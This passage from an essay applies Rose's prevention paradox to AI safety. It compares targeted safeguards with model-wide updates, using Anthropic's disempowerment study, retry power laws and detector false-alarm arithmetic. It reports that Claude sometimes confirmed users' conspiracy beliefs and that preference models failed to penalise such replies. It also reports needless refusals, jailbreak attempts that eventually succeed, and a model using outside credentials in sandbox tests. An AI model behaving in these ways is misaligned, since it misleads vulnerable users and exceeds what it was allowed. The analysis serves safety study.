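which is more than half when *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. In A's case *p* is 1%, so distress would have to make failure more than 99 times as likely, rather than 20 times, before distressed users had most of the failures.

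Distressed conversations can also produce most failures if they become more common. When they are 20 times as likely to fail as other conversations, this happens once they make up more than one conversation in 21, or 4.8%. The third assistant, with distress in 5% of its conversations, is just above that threshold.

Real risks seldom have only two levels. The log-normal distribution is a common model for a quantity that depends on many factors multiplied together. In this model, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation of that curve, σ, measures how unequal the risks are. When σ is 0, every unit has the same risk. When σ is 1, a unit one standard deviation above the middle of the curve has 2.7 times the median risk, and when σ is 3 it has 20 times.

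Now take the riskiest fraction *p* of the units. Let *z* be the point on the standard normal curve that a fraction *p* exceeds, which is 1.645 for the riskiest 5%. If risks are small, the riskiest fraction produces a share of the failures equal to

Φ(σ − *z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

The bell curve shows how many units lie at each point on a scale of log risk. Multiplying that number by the risk at that point gives the expected number of failures there. Risk grows exponentially along this scale, and a bell curve multiplied by an exponential is another bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. (The exponent in the formula for a bell curve is a quadratic, and adding a linear term moves its peak without changing its curvature.) The centre moves up by σ², which is σ standard deviations.

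The failures therefore also form a bell curve, centred σ standard deviations above the units' centre. The cut-off for the riskiest fraction is *z* standard deviations above the units' centre, so it is *z* − σ standard deviations above the failures' centre. The proportion of failures beyond the cut-off is Φ(σ − *z*).

| σ | Risk at the 5% cut-off, compared with the median | Failures from the riskiest 5% | Failures from the riskiest 1% |
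|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 5 times | 26% | 9% |
| 1.645 | 15 times | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 27 times | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | about 140 times | 91% | 75% |

The riskiest 5% produce exactly half of the failures when σ equals *z*. The axiom holds only if risk is less unequal than that, because the other 95% then produce most of the failures. Nothing about AI or disease in general determines whether σ is above or below *z*, so answering the question requires data.

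The formula can also give some units a failure probability above 1, which is impossible. With σ at 3 and a median risk of one in 10,000, it does this for about one unit in 1,000, and those units account for 47% of the failures it predicts. With a median risk of one in ten million, such units account for less than 1% of predicted failures.

Nobody observes a conversation's true risk, so a safety team can only sort conversations by what it can measure, such as the topic or the user's apparent mood. Suppose the true σ is 2, but the team's measurements capture only a quarter of the variance in log risk and the rest is unrelated to them. The risks the team can predict then have a σ of 1. The riskiest 5% of conversations produce 64% of failures, while the 5% that the team would pick out produce 26%. The axiom can therefore hold for the risks a developer can predict and fail for the true risks,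 which matters when the developer chooses a strategy.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Some of the best data on how a chatbot's risks are spread comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of the traffic, and two other models of the same generation handled most of the rest.

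The researchers were looking for *disempowerment*. By their definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals this directly, so the study mostly measured the potential for it. Anthropic's own summary of the results gives these approximate rates:

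| Potential for | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

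Reality distortion is the closest to a failure as defined here, since it depends on Claude doing something that Anthropic doesn't want. The severe levels of the other two depend more on how the user behaves, since a person can rely very heavily on a chatbot that is working as intended.

Researchers used AI models to screen and rate the sampled conversations instead of reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Another program grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarised them without identifying anyone.

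In some of the severe cases, users believed they were the target of a conspiracy, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it endorsed users' claims to be a prophet or a divine being. Reality distortion most often arose from Claude agreeing with the user, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these users sought agreement and built on it, and the potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

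The study also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so. They found no such signs for value judgements, possibly for the same reason.

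Risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, according to the paper's text, though the figure in Anthropic's chart is nearer 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of traffic.

An enormous number of conversations can produce few cases if the risk in each is low enough, as software shows. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the screening step removed technical conversations before Opus 4.5 could rate them. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, asked why the researchers considered coding help benign.

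Business and finance illustrates the axiom better. Its rate was only about 1.2%, an eighth of the rate for relationships in the same chart, but the topic came up in about 26% of conversations. Multiplying the two gives 0.3% of all conversations. The rates in the table above imply that between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, so between a sixth and a third of those conversations involved business or finance. Some of them will also have involved relationships, because a conversation could count under several topics.

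### Do vulnerable users account for most severe cases?

The study rated four "amplifying factors", which do not disempower anyone by themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The most common was vulnerability, which was severe (an acute crisis or a badly impaired ability to cope) in about one conversation in 300. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and severe deference to it as an authority in one in 3,900.

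Disempowerment potential mostly became more common as each factor became more severe. Vulnerability is therefore a reasonable case-level explanation, or at least a useful predictor. This pattern does not establish whether vulnerable users account for most of the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues give rounded figures for a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. Severely vulnerable users would account for most of the severe distortion potential only if it occurred in more than 38,000 of their conversations, or about 12.7% of them, compared with 0.076% of conversations overall. It would have to be over 330 times as likely in a conversation with a severely vulnerable user as in any other conversation.

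The paper does not report how often severe vulnerability and severe distortion occur together. It compares vulnerability with a much broader outcome, moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, so its results can't settle the question. The figure of 12.7% is possible but seems unlikely. If severe vulnerability made severe distortion 20 times as likely, as distress does for failures of assistant A, severely vulnerable users would account for only 6% of the cases. At 100 times as likely, they would account for 23%. I therefore think the axiom probably holds here, with severe vulnerability as the marker of high risk.

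The answer also depends on how high risk is defined. Adding moderately vulnerable users enlarges the group to about 2.1% of conversations. This larger group would account for most of the severe distortion if severe distortion appeared in 1.8% of their conversations, about 47 times the rate in everyone else's. That is much more plausible, so ordinary users could account for most cases under one definition of high risk and a minority under another.

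Classification errors make all of this less certain. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 labels in total. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating for 74% of them and came within one level for 96%. The sample deliberately included extra severe cases, so it is a poor guide to how often Opus 4.5 rates a harmless conversation as severely distorted. Another commenter on the forum post suspected that such false alarms could outnumber the real cases.

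The suspicion is reasonable. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 of the sampled conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations that passed, false alarms alone would produce nearly that many. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out a 1% error rate.

Random false alarms would fall mostly on users who aren't severely vulnerable, making the axiom look truer than it is. Users who are in crisis but never mention it would have the same effect, because the study counts them as stable. On the other hand, the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a harrowing conversation might raise both ratings and overstate vulnerable users' share of the cases.

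The results also cover only one company's chatbot in one week, and other figures, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT users in distress, are based on different definitions. The study counted conversations rather than people, so its results don't show whether a few users had many of the severe conversations.

### A rising rate

A change that affects everybody can raise the number of cases without making the high-risk group larger. Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

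The riskiest topics became more popular during that time, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability also increased, perhaps because users became more willing to talk about their troubles. Alternatively, better models may have given users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those they rated. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

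They did find a possible cause that would affect every user. People gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. A developer that trained a model on these ratings could end up rewarding the behaviour.

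The researchers also tested whether a more careful training signal would discourage disempowering replies. They used a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that disempower the user, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The prompts were unrepresentative by design and the grading was noisy, so the result doesn't explain the trend. But a training signal that fails to discourage these replies would affect conversations with all users, not only vulnerable ones.

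### When the system can try again

The spread of risk also determines which failures remain after repeated attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this using data from an earlier experiment. Pythia language models had made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

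If a model has probability *s* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails *k* times in a row is

(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

This falls exponentially. If *s* is 50%, for example, every further attempt halves the probability of failure. The data followed this pattern on each problem, but the average over all the problems fell much more slowly. It followed a power law, meaning that it was roughly proportional to *k*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*, so that each doubling of the number of attempts reduced failures by the same proportion. (Strictly, the researchers measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

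The two results are compatible because the problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, and after that the average failure rate depends on the ones it almost never solves. For example, if the values of *s* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts would be 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), which is a power law with *b* equal to 1 when *k* is large.

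| Attempts | Failure rate if *s* is 50% for every problem | Average failure rate if *s* is spread evenly | Share of the latter failures from the hardest 5% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% | 99% |

With a single attempt, the hardest 5% of problems produce only a tenth of the failures, so Rose's axiom holds. From the thirteenth attempt onwards, these problems produce most of the failures, because retrying has removed nearly all the failures that were easy to remove. A developer who lets a system check its work and try again can therefore expect the remaining failures to come from an ever smaller set of tasks.

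Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if enough problems have success probabilities close to zero, and that the distribution of these probabilities near zero determines *b*. In a separate experiment, attackers repeatedly tried to get models to break their rules, and the attackers' failure rate against a small model called Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster than any power law. The researchers explained that this exception occurred because every harmful prompt eventually worked on that model, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the fall in the average.

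Success rates are difficult to measure for the hardest problems. After 10,000 failed attempts, a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts looks the same as one it can never solve. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the whole distribution of success rates, including the number of problems too hard to measure individually. On artificial data with a known answer, this estimated *b* with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the average on logarithmic scales.

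## When does it pay to protect the high-risk few, and when to lower everyone's risk?

To choose between Rose's two strategies, a developer needs to know how much the available measures can achieve as well as how the risk is spread. A safeguard that prevents nearly every failure in a small group may do more good than an update that barely improves the model, even if most failures happen outside that group. Rose discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both strategies, but Ahern, Jones and colleagues (2008) found no empirical work on which conditions favour each one. They ran simulations that varied the treatment threshold, effect sizes and costs.

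### The break-even rule

The simplest version needs three quantities. *S* is the share of all failures that occur in the high-risk group. A targeted safeguard prevents a fraction *e* of the failures in that group, and a population strategy cuts the risk of every unit by a fraction *a*. The safeguard then prevents *e* × *S* of all failures, so the population strategy prevents more when

*a* > *e* × *S*.

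Assistant A has 1,190 failures per million conversations, 200 of them with distressed users, so *S* is 16.8%. Passing distressed users to a stricter model that prevents 90% of their failures would prevent 180 failures per million conversations. An update that cut every risk by 20% would prevent 238, more than the 200 that a perfect safeguard for distressed users would prevent. The stricter model and the update would prevent the same number of failures if the update cut every risk by 15.1%.

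The third assistant has the same risks but five times as many distressed conversations, which produce 1,000 of its 1,950 failures. For this assistant, the safeguard would prevent 900 failures and the update 390. Two companies could therefore rightly make opposite choices between the same two measures, even if each measure were equally effective at both companies.

A safeguard also has to reach high-risk people. If it covers only a fraction *c* of the high-risk group's failures, the population strategy prevents more when *a* > *c* × *e* × *S*. In medicine, *c* depends on whether high-risk people come for screening, accept treatment and continue it. For a chatbot, it depends mostly on whether a detector identifies them. If A's detector misses 40% of distressed conversations, the safeguard prevents 108 failures instead of 180, and an update that cut every risk by 9.1% would prevent as many.

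Manuel, Rosella and colleagues (2013) made this kind of comparison for Ontario in *Effectiveness of Community-Wide and Individual High-Risk Strategies to Prevent Diabetes*. They expected 4.7% of adults there to develop diabetes within five years, and estimated what it would take to prevent a tenth of those cases. Everyone's body mass index would have to fall by 3.5%, or the 4.5% of adults at highest risk would have to receive lifestyle counselling, which roughly halves the risk. Drugs, which cut the risk by 30%, would have to reach the 9.2% at highest risk.

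Targeting became less efficient as it expanded. To prevent 2.5% of cases, doctors would have to treat 1.4% of adults with drugs, or about 12 people for each case prevented. To prevent 20%, they would have to treat 30.6% of adults, or 31 people for each case, because they would run out of people at very high risk. A company that keeps lowering its detector's alarm threshold can expect the same loss of efficiency.

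All three routes looked difficult. After decades of trying, the best-performing countries had only recently managed to treat half of the people with high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats, and body mass index was still rising in most developed countries. The values of *a*, *c* and *e* that matter are the ones that somebody can achieve in practice.

### How imperfect prediction weakens targeting

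*S* has to be the share of failures in the group that the developer can find, which is usually smaller than the share in the group truly at highest risk. In the log-normal model of the previous section, the riskiest fraction *p* of units produces a share Φ(σ − *z*) of the failures. If the developer has only a risk score whose correlation with the true log risk is ρ, the fraction *p* with the highest scores produces

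Φ(ρσ − *z*).

The part of log risk that the score predicts has a standard deviation of ρσ. The remaining variation raises the average risk by the same factor at every score, so it doesn't affect the share of failures that occurs at each score.

This table takes σ as 2 and assumes that a safeguard prevents 90% of failures among the 5% of units with the highest scores:

| Correlation of score with true log risk (ρ) | Failures in the top 5% by score | Cut in everyone's risk that would prevent as many |
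|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 5% | 4.5% |

To compete with the safeguard, an update would have to remove more than half of all risk if prediction were perfect, but only a quarter if the correlation were 0.5.

A related problem is that a factor can be strongly associated with a disease and still be a poor screening test. Nicholas Wald and colleagues made this point in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999, and Noble and Bourret (2026) quote them in *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*. Researchers usually measure the association by comparing people at the two ends of the scale, such as the fifth with the highest readings and the fifth with the lowest. But most people are in between, including many of those who fall ill. Even if the odds of disease are 200 times as high in the top fifth as in the bottom fifth,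 a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people will typically detect no more than about 56% of those affected.

Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores in the prevention of disease*, applies this to polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. Each score has one bell curve among people who later develop the disease and another among people who don't. The test's performance depends on how far apart the curves are. To detect 80% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other people, the averages must differ by 2.5 standard deviations. For a typical polygenic score they differ by 0.4, and it detects 11%. (When the disease is rare, this distance plays the part of ρσ in the formula above, and Φ(0.4 − 1.645) is indeed 11%.)

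A complicated score may also do little better than a simple rule. Hingorani discusses a proposal to offer early breast cancer screening to women in their forties whose polygenic scores are in the top fifth. More than four million British women would need a genetic test, and the screening would avert an estimated 102 deaths a year. Lowering the screening age for all women from 50 to 48 would avert about as many without genetic tests. Before building an elaborate classifier, a safety team might check whether a crude signal, such as the topic of the conversation, would work well enough.

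Detectors of distress in chatbot conversations could be much more accurate than polygenic scores, because recognising something that is already happening is usually easier than predicting it. A user in crisis may describe the crisis in the conversation, while a polygenic score estimates the risk of a disease that may develop thirty years later. Detectors still can't identify distress that the user doesn't mention.

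### Most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 0.15% of an assistant's users are in acute crisis. A detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everybody else (its specificity). Among a million users:

| Users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Not in crisis | 998,500 | 9,985 |
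| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or 12%, are in crisis. The detector wrongly flags 1% of users who are not in crisis, but they outnumber those who are by 666 to 1. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.86% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Doctors face the same problem. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* notes that a test for a disease that affects three people in 1,000 can give more false positives than true ones.

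Checking the flagged users with a second detector can reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, it would confirm 1,215 of the users in crisis and about 100 of the others. Then 92% of the alarms would be genuine, but the system would miss 19% of crises instead of 10%. However, two AI detectors that read the same transcript are likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both could easily mistake someone writing a novel about suicide for a user in crisis. A human reviewer or a question to the user would provide more independent evidence.

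Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. It may be reasonable to show a helpline number to about seven people who don't need it in order to reach one who does, but it would not be reasonable to send the police to those seven people's homes. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors* distinguishes diseases in the same way. For a severe and highly contagious disease, doctors want a test that misses almost nobody, even if it gives many false alarms. When treatment can wait or has serious side effects, they want to be more certain before they treat.

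### Adding costs to the rule

Suppose that there would be *F* failures without either measure, that preventing one is worth *v*, and that the population strategy costs *K*ₚ and the high-risk strategy *K*ₕ. The population strategy is the better choice when

(*a* − *e* × *S*) × *F* × *v* > *K*ₚ − *K*ₕ.

For assistant A, the update prevents 58 more failures than the safeguard, so it is worth up to 58*v* more. The comparison includes money, computing time and any harm the measure does to people who didn't need it.

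*Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence* explains how these side effects affect the choice. If screening is cheap and harmless, limiting it to high-risk people makes little sense, because screening everybody finds more cancers. Limiting it makes more sense as screening becomes more harmful and the risk score more accurate. If the score is poor, leaving out the low-risk group gives up more benefit than the harm it avoids.

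For AI models, an important harm of this sort is *over-refusal*, which means refusing requests the model should have answered. A model may refuse to help a novelist with a murder scene or to answer a nurse's question about a lethal dose. If the developer wanted the model to answer, the refusal is itself a failure, though usually a milder one than those the measure was meant to prevent.

Suppose A's update makes the model more cautious in general, so that it needlessly refuses in 0.5% of ordinary conversations. The update would then add 4,950 needless refusals while preventing 238 serious failures, or about 21 refusals for each failure prevented.

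The safeguard adds refusals only in the conversations it flags. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, A's detector would flag 9,000 distressed conversations and 9,900 ordinary ones. If the stricter model prevented 90% of the failures in these conversations, it would prevent 171. If it also needlessly refused one in ten of the flagged conversations, it would add 1,890 refusals, about 11 for each failure prevented.

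The update would prevent 67 more failures than this safeguard but cause 3,060 more refusals. The update is the better choice only if a failure is at least 46 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may well be true when the failure is encouraging suicide and the refusal merely annoys somebody, but it is less likely when the failure is a rude reply.

The answer depends on how often the update needlessly refuses ordinary conversations. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the update would cause only 990 needless refusals and would be better than the safeguard on both counts. But a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would produce about one refusal at the lower rate and five at the higher, so a developer needs a much larger test to know which strategy is better.

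Making false alarms less harmful also helps. For example, when the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable block a request, an older model answers instead, so a wrongly blocked user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

### The dispute over heart disease

Rose argued that slightly lowering everyone's cholesterol and blood pressure would save more lives than treating people with high readings. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, replied that medicine had changed. In Rose's day, doctors typically gave drugs to people whose cholesterol was above a threshold. Twenty years later, doctors estimated a patient's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors, and had statins, which were more effective and less harmful than the older drugs.

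The researchers took data from a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults and estimated how many deaths from coronary heart disease three strategies would prevent over ten years among people aged 20 to 74. The last column follows from their rates per 100,000 people:

| Strategy | Share of people affected | Deaths prevented | People affected per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | 100% | 5,160 | about 2,400 |
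| Give statins to people with cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/l | 11.1% | 15,500 | about 90 |
| Give statins to people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 | about 44 |

The two statin strategies treat similar numbers of people, but selecting people by overall risk prevents more than twice as many deaths. Two thirds of those selected this way have cholesterol below the threshold, so the older approach would have missed them. The better score raised *S* in the break-even rule. Risk was also quite concentrated. More than half of the population had a ten-year risk of death below 0.1%, and this group accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths.

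The comparison favours drugs in one respect, because the statin figures assume that everybody takes the pills, whereas the 2% fall in cholesterol was observed over ten years in a study of populations in 21 countries. Manuel and colleagues calculated that the 2% fall would prevent as many deaths as treatment by overall risk if only 16% of patients took their statins, or as treatment by cholesterol alone if 30% did. If the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the fall in cholesterol, everybody's cholesterol would have to fall by around 13% to match treatment by overall risk with full adherence. The researchers thought that even 10% was optimistic.

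They deliberately avoided choosing between the two strategies and recommended using both. They also mentioned a study by Emberson and colleagues that favoured the population strategy. That study assumed a 10% reduction in both cholesterol and blood pressure, and it left out people who already had coronary heart disease. Those people accounted for 35% of all predicted deaths in the Canadian analysis, and doctors can easily find them.

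Existing patients were also central to a later debate in the *British Medical Journal*. According to bpac NZ, which advises New Zealand doctors, Rod Jackson of the University of Auckland argued for targeting people at high risk. Between a third and a half of cardiac events occur in the roughly 6% of people who have already had one. Three kinds of drug together could prevent at least two thirds of those events, so even if only half of the patients took them, there could be 10% fewer events over ten years. With *c* at one half, *e* at two thirds and *S* between a third and a half, the rule gives a similar reduction of 11% to 17%. Simon Capewell of the University of Liverpool argued that population-wide strategies would achieve more.

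Capewell later worked with Kypridemos, Allen and others on *Cardiovascular screening to reduce the burden from cardiovascular disease* (2016), a simulation of England's population. It projected about 1.4 million new cases of heart disease and stroke between 2016 and 2030. Screening all eligible adults aged 40 to 74 would prevent or postpone about 19,000 of these cases, compared with 67,000 for a package of population-wide measures that included a tax on sugary drinks, compulsory limits on salt in processed food, subsidies for fruit and vegetables, and stronger tobacco control.

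This study and the Canadian one made the same comparison with very different numbers, so their seemingly opposite results don't refute each other. Kypridemos and colleagues assumed that half of the eligible people would attend screening, that doctors would prescribe statins to only about a quarter of those at the highest risk who also had raised cholesterol, and that some patients would stop taking them. They left out people who already had heart disease. Their population strategy also acted on smoking, weight, diet and blood pressure, whereas the Canadian one only lowered cholesterol slightly. A company with a different detector and a different update couldn't use either result to decide what to do.

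### Do population strategies widen inequality?

Screening can widen inequality because people have to take part in both the tests and the treatment, which is easier for those with more money, time and education. Kypridemos and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether this happened with England's health checks. A national study found no difference in coverage between rich and poor areas, but several smaller, more detailed studies found much lower uptake in deprived areas.

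Laws and regulations require less effort from individuals. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* cites Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and Finland's halving of salt in processed food. People benefit from these whether or not they see a doctor. But a population strategy that relies on people acting on advice, such as a campaign for healthier eating, could favour the well-off, as screening can.

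In the English simulation, the population measures prevented 6.2% of cases in the most deprived fifth of areas and 4.1% in the least deprived, which narrowed the gap between them. Screening everyone made little difference to the gap. Screening only in the two most deprived fifths narrowed it more than the population measures did, though it prevented far fewer cases. Combining this targeted screening with the population measures narrowed it most. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a measure's effect on inequality depends more on whom it reaches than on which of Rose's strategies it belongs to.

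Users of a chatbot don't have to sign up for a safeguard that monitors every conversation, which removes the main reason why screening favours the well-off. The detector may still work better for some people than for others. Suppose half of A's 200 failures with distressed users occur in English and half in other languages, and the detector flags 90% of distressed conversations in English but only 45% of those in other languages. If a stricter model prevents 90% of the failures in flagged conversations, 19 failures would remain in English and about 60 in other languages. The two groups had the same risk before the safeguard, but would have very different risks after it. A model update tested mostly in English could create a similar gap.

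### Helping those at greatest risk or preventing the most harm

Some people resist population strategies even when they accept the arithmetic. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who, after giving a talk in praise of Rose's ideas, complained that a friend had been fined for driving at just over 80 on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why the police bothered with people like that rather than with boy-racers. Rose's ideas explain why, since a great many drivers going slightly too fast may cause more accidents than a few going much too fast.

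John suggests that we have two separate moral reasons, one to help those at the greatest risk and another to improve the health of the whole population. Sometimes we can't act fully on both. One could instead conclude that people are bad at this sort of reasoning.

Assistant A's developer could face such a conflict. The 20% update prevents 58 more failures than the original safeguard, which prevented 180. But distressed users have 160 failures with the update and only 20 with the safeguard. Choosing the update therefore means accepting 140 more failures among people in distress to prevent 198 among everyone else.

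Part of this conflict may come from treating all failures as equally bad. If a failure with a distressed user does *w* times as much harm as any other, the safeguard prevents 180*w* units of harm and the update prevents 40*w* + 198. The safeguard therefore prevents more once *w* exceeds about 1.4. A bad reply to someone considering suicide is surely more than 1.4 times as harmful as a typical bad reply, so a developer who wants to prevent the most harm should choose the safeguard here. This suggests defining *S* as a share of harm rather than a share of failures. John's conflict would then remain only where helping the people at greatest risk prevented less total harm than lowering everyone's risk.

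On Fuller's reading, a population strategy targets a feature of the population rather than its lower-risk members, so people at high risk may benefit too. Vaccination is the clearest example. If each infected person would infect 2.5 others in a population without immunity, an epidemic shrinks once more than 60% of people are immune. This protects frail people even if they are unvaccinated. The high-risk strategy might instead advise them to avoid contact with others.

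On Fuller's reading, the decision looks less like a choice between two groups of users, because distressed users individually gain the most from the 20% update. It lowers the risk in a distressed conversation by 0.4 percentage points, and in an ordinary one by only 0.02. But Fuller does not try to settle the ethics of the choice, and a company that can afford only one of the two measures still has to decide how much extra weight, if any, to give to people at high risk.

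### What is different about AI

In medicine, population strategies tend to be slow because governments have to pass laws, manufacturers have to change recipes, and millions of people have to change their habits. A 2% fall in cholesterol took a decade. But an AI company can replace the model for all its users within days, without having to persuade them to do anything.

Lowering everyone's risk can also prevent more failures than a targeted safeguard. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files about 92% less often than Mythos 5. If a reduction anywhere near that carried over to ordinary use, hardly any targeted safeguard could match it, because *e* × *S* would have to be about that high. Retraining costs about the same whether the model then has a million conversations or a billion, while the total cost of checking or rerouting conversations grows with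 use, although the cost per conversation may be small.

But an update spreads its mistakes as widely as its benefits. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to a service with 500 million weekly users and began withdrawing it within days. A faulty safeguard for distressed users would mainly have affected the conversations it flagged.

A's update prevents 58 more failures per million conversations than the safeguard that prevents 180, but that advantage would disappear if the update also introduced a new kind of failure in one conversation in 17,000. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would be unlikely to reveal such a problem. In a trial of 10,000 conversations, A would have about 12 failures anyway, and the new fault would add 0.6 on average. The same trial would have a good chance of detecting an update that tripled the failure rate. Gradual release therefore protects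 well against large increases in risk but poorly against small ones, which can still cause many failures when they affect everyone.

### Using both

A developer often doesn't have to choose. If A's developer adopts both the 20% update and the safeguard that prevents 90% of failures with distressed users, the safeguard prevents 180 failures and the update prevents a fifth of the remaining 1,010. That makes 382. The separate effects add up to 418, and the difference of 36 consists of failures that either measure alone would have prevented. In general, if the measures work independently, together they prevent a share

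*a* + *eS* − *aeS*

of all failures. The overlap, *aeS*, is small when either the update or the safeguard prevents only a small share by itself.

In the English simulation, the benefits of the two strategies overlapped little. Population measures alone prevented or postponed 67,000 cases, screening in deprived areas alone 17,000, and the two together 82,000, only 2,000 fewer than the sum. The history of heart disease also suggests that both strategies can matter. In *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022) combined 22 studies covering 500 million people and attributed 48% of the fall in coronary deaths to the population strategy and 42% to medical care. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 19% to 73% for the population strategy and from 25% to 56% for medical care, so the evidence that the population strategy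 contributed more is weak.

The overlap is larger when both measures correct the same weakness. If an update made A's main model respond to distress as well as the stricter model does, passing those users to the stricter model would add almost no benefit, but any delays and needless refusals it caused would remain. A developer should therefore remeasure a safeguard's benefit after each major update.

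An update can make a safeguard more important. Suppose retraining halves A's failures in ordinary conversations but doesn't reduce failures among users in distress. The total falls from 1,190 to 695, and distressed users' share rises from 17% to 29%. The safeguard would still prevent 180 failures. To prevent as many, a further update would have to cut every risk by 26%, whereas a 15% cut would have been enough before the retraining.

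## What can incident records show about failure rates?

Anyone estimating how many failures a measure would prevent needs to know how many failures there are and how much the systems were used. A company can usually get both numbers from its own logs. Regulators, journalists and customers can't see those logs, so they mostly depend on public records of AI incidents. Epidemiologists would call such a record a *case series*, meaning a collection of cases without a comparison group. It omits the conversations or journeys that went well, so nobody can use it alone to calculate a failure rate, or even the odds ratio that a case-control study would give.

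### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the database received by about mid-2026. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number was 1828.

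The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated record, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

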